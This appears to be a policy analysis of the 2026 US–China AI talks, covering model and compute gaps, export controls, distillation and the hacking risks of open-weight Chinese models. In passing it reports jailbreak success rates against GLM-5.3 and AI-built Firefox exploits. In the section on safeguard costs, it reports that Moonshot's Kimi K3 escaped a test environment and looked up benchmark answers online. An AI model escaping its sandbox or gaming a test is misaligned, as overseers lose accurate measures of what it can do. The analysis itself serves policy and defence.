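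Bessent's reply was less of an admission than it sounded, and he may only have meant that he had not seen the new Reuters story. Eamon Javers, CNBC's correspondent in Beijing, said on air that the approvals appeared to date from December and January and that Reuters had uncovered new details about them. The Next Web wrote that Washington had cleared the companies shortly before the leaders met. Javers was probably closer to the truth, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told a Senate hearing in April that Beijing had not yet let Chinese companies buy the chips, according to the Reuters report carried by The Standard.

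The licences already required Chinese buyers to show that they had adequate security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes. These safeguards were American conditions on hardware sales, and Bessent did not connect them with the best practices he had in mind for AI models.

Other officials did little to clarify whether chips would be part of the AI talks. Early on Friday, Beijing time, Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) reported an interview in which Greer, the trade representative, said that "we did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting". He also said that whether to accept the H200s was China's "sovereign decision" (Hunnicutt, 2026). Later that day Trump said that he and Xi had discussed the H200. Both men may have been right, since Greer spoke before the summit's second day and the sale of an approved chip is a smaller subject than the controls as a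 whole. But neither said whether Washington would keep the controls out of the AI talks.

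## Whether an American lead makes talks possible

Bessent's remark could mean that the American lead makes Beijing want to talk, or that it makes talking an acceptable risk for Washington. Both readings assume that the United States is ahead, which it is, though estimates of its lead range from about two months to more than eight. It is much harder to show that the lead has either effect.

### The gap between models

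The best official measurement from the time of the summit came from the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). About two weeks before Bessent's interview, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then used a statistical method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each problem's difficulty together. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given problem, so if DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would solve it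 about 93 percent of the time.

The gap varied greatly by subject. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test that CAISI built, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. DeepSeek V4 also did much worse on hacking problems, the ones that worried Bessent.

DeepSeek's own figures put its model only about two months behind. But the company chose which benchmarks to report, and most developers can prepare for a published test or train on its problems by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private tests. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on those tests, compared with four to six months on public ones.

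CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export controls, so it has a stake in how Chinese models are rated. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. CAISI's figure is probably more accurate than DeepSeek's for tasks that a model has not been trained on.

By the end of the year, a different measurement gave a much smaller gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December, that was a model Anthropic had released 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind.

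Raschka's figure depends heavily on the day he chose. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days, and it then grew by a day every day because Moonshot released nothing better. Counted from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, the gap was only 52 days. Willison (2026) noted that day, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that only one American model scored higher than Kimi on another index, by 58 points to 55. By December, Anthropic had a new model at the top.

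These two studies used different tests, so they do not show that the American lead fell from eight months to three between May and December. Raschka's series does show Chinese models catching up. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But these are three selected releases, and other estimates from 2026 are higher. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* on 12 November, put American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones.

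All of these comparisons leave out models that the public cannot use. CAISI compared publicly released models, so its eight-month figure did not count Mythos, the model that had done most to bring about the talks. Raschka likewise warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists several setbacks, including OpenAI's cancellation of a release in September over safety concerns. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in June, public comparisons will make the company look five months less advanced than it is.

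Chinese companies can hold models back too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo published on the day of Bessent's interview, says that they have begun to keep their best ones private. Mythos and the cancelled OpenAI model suggest that the real American lead is larger than public models indicate, but outsiders cannot say by how much. Chinese officials also have to guess, and their motives depend on how large they believe the lead is.

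### The gap in computing power

America's lead in chips is much larger than its lead in models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. It estimates that the Chinese site had about 7 percent of the American site's computing capacity.

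Huawei does not publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, estimated it from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and estimated how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales to infer the likely types and numbers of chips. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for such comparisons, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the highest figure would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

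The two researchers searched the main Chinese centres and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it is not an unusually weak example. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to about 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

Estimates of national computing power, which a comparison of two buildings cannot provide, also heavily favour the United States. Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one and Parrack at nine to one, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. The gap in production is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China's share of existing computing power is higher than its share of production because Chinese companies also use American chips, some bought legally and some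 smuggled.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans. Using older figures, it judged that China could do this for the training runs of the time, though later runs would need far more. Horinger gives some reason to doubt that China can still do so at home, since one American site now has about 14 times the capacity of one of China's largest. However, Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which satellite images of Inner Mongolia would not show.

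Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones with perhaps a ninth of the computing power. Anthropic attributes this to their talented researchers, access to restricted chips and use of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs from American models. A laboratory that knows a result is possible can also skip many of the experiments that failed on the way to it. The American lead in models is therefore less secure than the lead in chips, and Bessent did not say which lead he meant.

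### Why Beijing wanted to talk

Beijing was interested in AI talks before Mythos, so the sudden American advance of April 2026 cannot be the original reason, though it may have made Beijing keener. China sent a delegation to Geneva in 2024, and the former Biden official Chris McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government had long sought a regular dialogue.

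One possible motive for Beijing to hold talks is fear of the same attacks that worried American banks. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent eight days in China in 2026 and had about 30 conversations about AI. He told The Wire China that people kept raising safety before he did, although his friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect indifference. He also said that Beijing does not want criminals to have powerful models and likes to regulate the internet.

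Mallaby was cautious about this evidence. He mostly met researchers, company staff and readers of his book, and his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. His trip shows that influential Chinese people worry about AI safety, but it is weaker evidence of what the officials who decide whether to negotiate think.

Fear of criminals also has little to do with who is ahead. A criminal with a powerful model would endanger China's banks whichever country had built the model, and the danger would grow as Chinese companies published stronger ones. Fear of the American government does depend on the lead. A Chinese security analyst quoted in Anthropic's memo reacted to Mythos by comparing China to someone sharpening swords while the other side had set up a Gatling gun. Beijing might want talks to learn what Mythos could do, or to limit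 its use, which Bessent's protocol would not do.

McGuire suspects that Beijing mainly wants concessions on chips, and notes that China's companies and leaders have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. If he is right, Bessent was correct that the American lead makes China willing to talk, but China's goal in the talks would be to end that lead.

Beijing's behaviour in May 2026 fits this explanation only partly. Its reluctance to accept the H200 would be odd if it wanted American chips above all, though it may have been holding out for better chips or for the machines to make its own. Greer said the leaders' meeting did not cover chip export controls, which suggests that Beijing did not make easing them a condition for agreeing to talk, though it could still raise the issue once the talks began.

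A third explanation is that China wanted to be treated as an equal. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington stressed purchases and other practical gains, while Beijing stressed status and rules of conduct. Liu concludes that Xi wanted time, predictability and recognition, and that he welcomes being treated as Washington's main counterpart. She was writing about the relationship as a whole, but AI talks between what Bessent called "two AI superpowers" would offer this kind of recognition.

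All three motives were probably present. The wish for chips and recognition can explain why Beijing was interested before 2026, and Mythos gave both governments a new danger to discuss. Only the wish for chips and the fear of American power depend on China being behind. If Chinese models caught up, Beijing would still want recognition and would have more reason to worry about what criminals could do with Chinese models. Beijing could therefore stay interested in talks after the American lead ended, contrary to what Bessent's remark implies.

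### The precedent of the Soviet arms talks

The Cold War is one test of whether a rival negotiates because it is behind. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks on limiting nuclear missiles and the defences against them. The Soviet Union then had far fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States but was building them quickly. Its premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on missile defences when he met Johnson that June.

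Moscow agreed to negotiate in mid-1968, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. By then the Soviet Union had about as many land-based intercontinental missiles as the United States, although the Americans remained ahead in bombers and warheads. The talks produced a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. The two leaders signed both in May 1972.

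This sequence counts against Bessent's argument. Moscow was reluctant to negotiate when it was well behind and did so as it approached parity, probably because an earlier limit would have preserved its inferiority. Chinese strategists appear to reason the same way. McGuire, who also worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, reports that leading Chinese military writers describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.

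One Cold War episode supports Bessent's case. In 1969 the Nixon administration won the Senate's approval for a new missile defence system, and its officials later credited that system with making Moscow want the limits it had rejected two years before. A rival may well agree to restrict a particular weapon if it fears that the other side will build a better one. But this would work with AI only if Washington offered to limit its own models in return, and Bessent had offered no such limits.

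The United States and the Soviet Union did not need nuclear parity to make agreements that left the balance of forces unchanged. In 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, they set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. McGuire attributes both agreements to the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis nine months earlier, rather than to the American lead, and argues that Chinese leaders have no similar experience to draw on. Mythos alarmed the American and Chinese governments in 2026, though far less than the missile crisis had alarmed Washington and Moscow.

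Bessent's protocol looks most like the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which Washington and Moscow supported because neither wanted other countries to have them. Mallaby proposes an AI agreement based on that treaty. He acknowledges an objection from the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, who points out that a nuclear weapon is easy to recognise, while the same AI model can do both harmless and dangerous work. An AI treaty would therefore have trouble defining what it forbids. This difficulty is serious, but no more so with an American lead of three months than with one of three years.

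### The dispute over export controls

If a lead makes talks possible, Washington should presumably try to enlarge it, as McGuire and Anthropic recommended in May 2026. McGuire wanted talks limited to safety and a "maximum pressure" campaign to close the gaps in the export controls. Chinese companies could still buy some American chips, smuggle others, rent computing power abroad and use American tools to make their own chips. He wrote that closing these routes could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

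He argues that China will refuse any limit that would slow it down as long as it believes it can catch up. If the gap were wide and growing, Beijing would begin to see American AI as a serious threat to its security. It would then accept limits on its own models in exchange for even modest limits on American ones, and it would keep its promises for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.

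Bessent and McGuire both thought an American lead would help, but Bessent believed the existing lead was enough for useful talks, while McGuire thought an effective agreement would not be possible until the lead was much larger. McGuire also wrote that no agreement could be verified at present, so his plan relied on future American models to detect violations. He did not explain how they would do this.

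Anthropic focused more on how a close race would affect the United States. If Chinese laboratories were level or just behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of losing. A large lead would relieve that pressure on the American side. Anthropic thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible if Washington tightened the controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. It supported talks with Chinese experts on safety and expected them to go best while the United States was far ahead.

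Anthropic would gain commercially from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, but that does not make its argument wrong. The argument is weak because even a two-year lead over China would not relieve the pressure from other American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another for customers, and in May 2026 they were closer to each other than to any Chinese laboratory.

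Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, criticized the memo for ignoring the diplomatic consequences. According to Domino Theory, he said it did not explain why deeper cooperation on safety would survive "sharper competitive denial". He argued that a strategy that publicly attributes China's progress to theft and loopholes would make technical dialogue "harder, not easier".

The record supports a modest version of Triolo's objection. The United States introduced sweeping chip controls in October 2022, and Beijing still agreed to AI talks in 2023 and again in 2026, so the controls did not prevent dialogue. But discussion of them took up much of the only session held. Engineers would also find it hard to share details of how their models fail if one side regarded the other as thieves. Tighter controls might therefore make the meetings less useful without ending them.

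Mallaby went further and suggested that Washington could offer to loosen the controls in exchange for a safety pact. He had supported the controls in January 2023, when he expected them to keep China away from the frontier. By 2026 he thought they had slowed China only a little, since he estimated it was six months behind. He would not give them up without getting something in return, but he called the exchange "worth considering" if Beijing agreed to strict terms. Both governments would review powerful models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and neither would allow companies to publish the weights. He thought other countries would have to follow because none had an independent AI industry.

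McGuire's answer, which Mallaby himself passed on to The Wire China, is that the controls will matter more with time. Each generation of models needs more computing power, so a chip shortage that sets China back six months now could set it back much more later. Distillation will also become harder if American companies restrict access to their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

The two men disagree mainly about whether the gap will widen, and the public evidence from the rest of 2026 does not favour McGuire. Chinese open-weight models were closer to the frontier in November than their predecessors had been on release, even though the American advantage in chips was growing. But Washington never tried the full set of controls McGuire wanted, and American labs may have moved further ahead in private.

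The bargain would also be risky for Washington, because Beijing could abandon a promise about model releases at any time and Washington could not take back chips it had already delivered. Selling the chips in small batches, each only if China had kept its side of the agreement, would reduce this risk, but it would require a way to check compliance, which neither government had.

### What a three-month lead would buy

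Whether the lead gives Washington enough time for safety measures depends on how long the measures take. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that after building a much stronger model, a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This would give people time to find out whether the model was safe before it influenced its successor.

If only American companies wait and they make no progress while waiting, and Chinese companies continue at their usual speed, each day of waiting shortens the lead by one day. The 93-day lead that Raschka measured on 3 December would shrink to 33 days after a 60-day wait and to 3 days after a 90-day wait.

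| Lead before the wait | After 60 days | After 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 days (Raschka, 4 November) | 4 days | China 26 days ahead |
| 93 days (Raschka, 3 December) | 33 days | 3 days |
| About 240 days (CAISI, May) | About 180 days | About 150 days |

On these assumptions, a three-month lead is long enough for only one wait. A second would put China ahead unless the United States had rebuilt its lead in between. With CAISI's figure of eight months, American companies could wait twice and still be ahead, so the dispute about how to measure the lead has large practical consequences.

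A 90-day wait would probably shorten the American lead by less than 90 days, because research would not stop. Amodei's rule would restrict only one use of the new model, and engineers could keep working with older ones. If they kept up half their normal pace, the lead would shrink by 45 days, to 48.

Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, gives further reasons to expect a smaller loss. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. He also estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that speed, it could make up 90 lost days in about 100 days.

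That last estimate is hard to reconcile with the public measurements. If American laboratories worked almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown quickly, but on Raschka's index it did not. Chinese copying probably explains part of the difference. If so, a pause in American progress would also slow China, because its laboratories would have less to copy. The United States would then lose less of its lead by waiting than the simple subtraction suggests.

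The more AI speeds up research, the more progress a laboratory loses by not using its best model, and a Chinese company that did not wait could gain ground faster than it does now. Theft could also eliminate the American lead altogether. Parrack warns that American laboratories are not on course to protect the weights of their models against a foreign government, though he adds that a slower pace would give them time to improve their security.

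Parrack thinks the United States could risk going slower even if the two countries' models were equal, because with nine times the computing power it could run about nine times as many copies. The extra copies would be a real advantage in the economy and in defending computer networks. They would help less against a criminal with a downloaded model, who may need to find only one unrepaired flaw.

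If Chinese companies waited as long as American ones, the United States would keep its whole lead. A country with a short lead therefore has more to gain from an agreement than a country with a long one, which can be careful on its own. But the United States would have difficulty knowing whether the Chinese companies had really waited. In the 1970s, each superpower could count the other's missile silos from space. Cottier and Bye could estimate the number of chips at Horinger from its cooling towers, but satellite images cannot show whether the models running on those chips are helping to build newer models.

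## Keeping powerful models from non-state actors without slowing development

A criminal or terrorist group can obtain a powerful model's abilities in four ways. It can steal the weights, use the developer's service under a false identity, download weights that a developer has published, or use a model distilled from a stronger one. Keeping such groups away from the best models, as Bessent wants, would require safeguards against all four, because a group that fails at one can try another. Governments cannot apply most of these safeguards themselves, because companies store the weights, admit the customers and decide what to publish. A protocol would therefore consist largely of measures that Washington and Beijing ask or order their companies to take.

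### Theft and false identities

Developers make model weights harder to steal by limiting how many employees can access them, encrypting stored copies and watching for unusually large transfers out of their data centres. Cloud companies that rent them computers have to take the same care. Both governments would lose if a gang stole a frontier model, but each also employs spies who would like the other country's weights, and measures that keep out gangs also help keep out spies. Washington and Beijing could therefore endorse the general principle of securing weights, but they are unlikely to tell each other how their laboratories protect themselves. Each can also tighten security at home without an agreement.

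Protecting model weights from theft matters less when a company plans to publish them. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after it began selling access to the model, so a thief who copied them on the first day would have had them only that much earlier than everyone else.

A group that cannot steal a closed model may still be able to buy access to it unless the developer verifies customers' identities. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In August 2026, Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions of its new model, GLM-5.3, to selected partners and verified users at first, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

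Customer checks are probably the easiest practice for the two governments to agree on. Companies in both countries already use them, and neither government gains when a fraudster opens an account. Officials could compare standards for verifying customers without revealing how any model works. Exchanging suspects' names would be harder, because Washington and Beijing do not always agree on who is a criminal.

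A customer with a verified identity can still be a criminal, so the service also needs to refuse dangerous requests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, but SaferAI, an outside nonprofit, had found much the same weakness in Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. That model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

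### Distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies object when a competitor distils theirs without permission. Distillation requires many of the stronger model's answers, so companies can look for groups of accounts that send similar questions in bulk, limit how much any customer can collect, and check identities.

A gang is unlikely to distil a frontier model itself, because it would need the chips and skill to train a large model. It is more likely to download a model that a company has distilled and published. Such a model may have much of the original's hacking ability but none of its monitoring, which runs on the original developer's computers.

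The two governments' interests conflict on this issue. Anthropic had complained about Chinese companies' fraudulent accounts, and shortly before the Beijing summit the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. When Beijing confirmed the AI talks on 19 May, its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two countries "should work together to promote the development and governance of AI", according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance*. The quoted remark does not address the accusation.

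A Chinese company could argue that buying a model's answers is different from stealing its weights, and that American developers trained their own models on text without the writers' consent. These arguments are somewhat persuasive if the company is an ordinary paying customer, but much less so if it opened accounts under false names.

A check good enough to stop a terrorist would also stop a Chinese laboratory's hidden accounts, which complicates any protocol. Beijing might suspect Washington of using terrorism as an excuse to hold back Chinese companies. Negotiators could avoid this dispute by agreeing on customer checks and leaving distillation out of the text.

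### Published weights

Access rules can't be enforced once a developer has published a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that even training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little lasting protection, because anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. The developer therefore has to apply any lasting safeguard before publication, and its government can require it to do so.

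Chinese companies published the strongest open-weight models in late 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than the leading models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek on a combined index of benchmarks. The French company Mistral also publishes large models. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December.

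Comparing Ergo with the Chinese model Kimi gives a rough idea of what a ban on Chinese releases could achieve. On 3 December, Raschka found that Ergo matched a score that a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. For Kimi, the gap was 93 days. If Chinese companies had never published their weights, the best downloadable model would therefore have been at most 84 days further behind, assuming that Amazon learned nothing from the Chinese models. That delay would give people useful time to repair software, but criminals would still get the abilities eventually. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would also not bind the French company Mistral.

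The cost of computing provides some protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, too many for an ordinary computer to run. But a criminal could rent suitable machines, and using them can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Cloud companies could check who rents their machines, but a group with its own hardware would escape the check. The hardware barrier also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records the group's 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year.

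There is some evidence that Beijing shares Washington's concern. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The draft's effect on open-weight models would depend on how officials interpreted it. Anyone abroad can download published weights, so publication might count as an export, and a general-purpose model good at finding flaws might count as a restricted tool. A strict reading would affect many of China's best models, which is a reason to expect a looser one.

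### When Mythos-like ability became downloadable

AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models preparation time. Defenders with the best closed models can use it to find and fix flaws before criminals can download equally capable models.

AISI measured this lag in hacking with 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks. One network required 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models rank than of what any of them could do against a well-defended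 target such as a bank.

Epoch AI reached a similar figure by a different method. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October, put the lag at six to seven months, using an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March, at 157, and just below two models from April, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos at 165. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

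If a downloadable model of comparable ability follows the 7 April announcement of Mythos by six to seven months, it would appear between 7 October and 7 November.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had arguably matched Mythos before then. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and released the weights about two weeks later, less than five months after the Mythos announcement. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as their example. It still scored five points below Mythos on Epoch AI's index. Both findings can be true, because a model can have the ability that made Mythos alarming, building complete attacks on its own, but succeed less often than Mythos does.

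Moonshot published the weights of the next candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, within the predicted period. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, about five months after Mythos 5.

The estimate was therefore about right or slightly too long, partly because Epoch AI measured the lag in mid-October, about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights became public. At release, the lag was closer to five months. A bank deciding how quickly to repair its systems should use the shorter figure, because an attacker can download a model the day it is released.

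### The dispute over publishing weights

AISI warns about the dangers of open-weight models but also lists several of their advantages. An organisation can run one on its own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study its inner workings. Customers pay only for the computing, and developers of closed models have to compete with that price.

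Some of these advantages help defenders directly. Moonshot argues that published weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that few people look at. A community bank that Anthropic did not admit to its Mythos programme could search its own code with a downloaded model, without showing it to anyone. Fasano and colleagues also accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3.

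The main argument against publishing is that nobody can undo it. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) described a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries. Uren, a cybersecurity writer, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought powerful hacking abilities could be confined to well-meaning users, and he agreed.

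Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, asked the pessimists why GLM-5.3 had not caused a disaster if a downloadable Mythos would. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he concluded that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. After a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October", he largely kept his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted that he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

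Lambert is right that an attack needs more than a capable model. In an experiment he discusses, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser, but an attacker would still have had to get a victim to visit a hostile website. However, his conclusion about April does not follow from what happened in September. By then, defenders had been using Mythos for about five months and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The calm in September could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the defenders' head start worked.

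The head start has limits too, because some maintainers could not keep up with the repairs. A published repair can also help attackers until users install it, and better models make that period more dangerous. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The evidence from 2026 supports treating open-weight models as a serious and growing danger, but not the most frightening predictions made in April.

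### Removing the hacking skill before release

Moonshot tried a compromise with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking-related material from the training data but keeping the general programming skills, and then published the model. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts.

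The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but the model was still a very capable hacking tool. The previous version, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count, so a criminal who wanted the missing skill could download that model instead. One company's restraint does little unless its competitors do the same, which is a good argument for a common standard.

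Moonshot's stated limit is also looser than it sounds. The company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but closed models set that frontier, so the limit rises as they improve. Under this rule, Moonshot could publish a model as dangerous as Mythos once an American company had built something better, as several had by October.

Another difficulty is that a model that looks fairly safe when its developer publishes it can become far more dangerous after someone else trains it further. The jump from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro illustrates this, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as the old one with much more training. Few criminal groups could afford training on Moonshot's scale, but a company or a government could do it and publish the result.

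### What the safeguards cost developers

Whether Bessent could have both the most innovation and the highest level of safety depends on which safeguards the protocol includes.

Protecting the weights, checking customers and reporting incidents take little of a developer's time. Tight security costs money and annoys researchers, but it need not delay a release, and it protects the company's most valuable property. Customer checks delay access to a model without delaying its development, although some legitimate users, such as independent security researchers, will fail them or give up. An incident notice takes a few hours of work and may embarrass the developer. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A notice about this could have helped other laboratories check their own tests without slowing Moonshot down.

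Testing can delay a release, though the delays in 2026 were short. Z.ai spent about two weeks on checks with outside security partners before it published GLM-5.3. That was a small delay for a company already months behind the frontier.

Governments can also test an open-weight model before anyone can download it, because Chinese companies often sell access first and publish the weights later. American and British officials did this with Kimi K3, publishing NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The results were reassuring, with Kimi K3 scoring 32.2 percent and the top American models averaging 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). But if the results had been alarming, Washington and London could not have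 ordered a Chinese company to withhold the weights. A protocol for that situation would be more useful than another promise to test.

Limits on publishing weights would harm development more than any other safeguard. A ban would stop outside developers from building on a model and would take away the main attraction of many Chinese companies' products. It would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. Bessent could accept a ban without much harm to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but Beijing would probably see it as an American attempt to remove cheap competitors.

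Filtering the training data holds back development less. Moonshot's model scored 65.7 percent on a difficult programming test after filtering, almost the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. But the filtering was modest. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer that tried to remove much more of a model's hacking ability would probably make it worse at programming, its main use.

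Bessent's condition is easy to meet for closed models but hard for open-weight ones. The safeguards that do little to slow development address theft and false identities, but they can't restrict a model that anyone can download. For open-weight models, the two governments would have to accept some loss of innovation or settle for delaying criminals instead of stopping them.

Companies could delay non-state actors by waiting longer between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. If Moonshot had waited three months instead of 12 days, it could have earned money from Kimi K3.1 Pro in the meantime, and defenders would have had until late January 2027 to prepare. Outside developers would have lost those months of working with the weights, and Moonshot would have lost customers to DeepSeek unless DeepSeek waited too. But a promise to wait is one of the few AI promises that each government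 could check without inspecting the other's laboratories, because a company cannot publish its weights in secret.

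## How Beijing and Congress answered, and why the first meeting was delayed

Washington and Beijing had to meet before they could agree on waiting periods or any other safeguard. Bessent said on 14 May that they would meet, but no official text from either government confirmed this until five days later.

### The official texts of 14 to 19 May

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its readout of the Xi–Trump talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), at 3 p.m. Beijing time on 14 May, the day of Bessent's interview. The readout names trade, health, agriculture, tourism, personal exchanges and law enforcement as fields for more cooperation, but does not mention AI.

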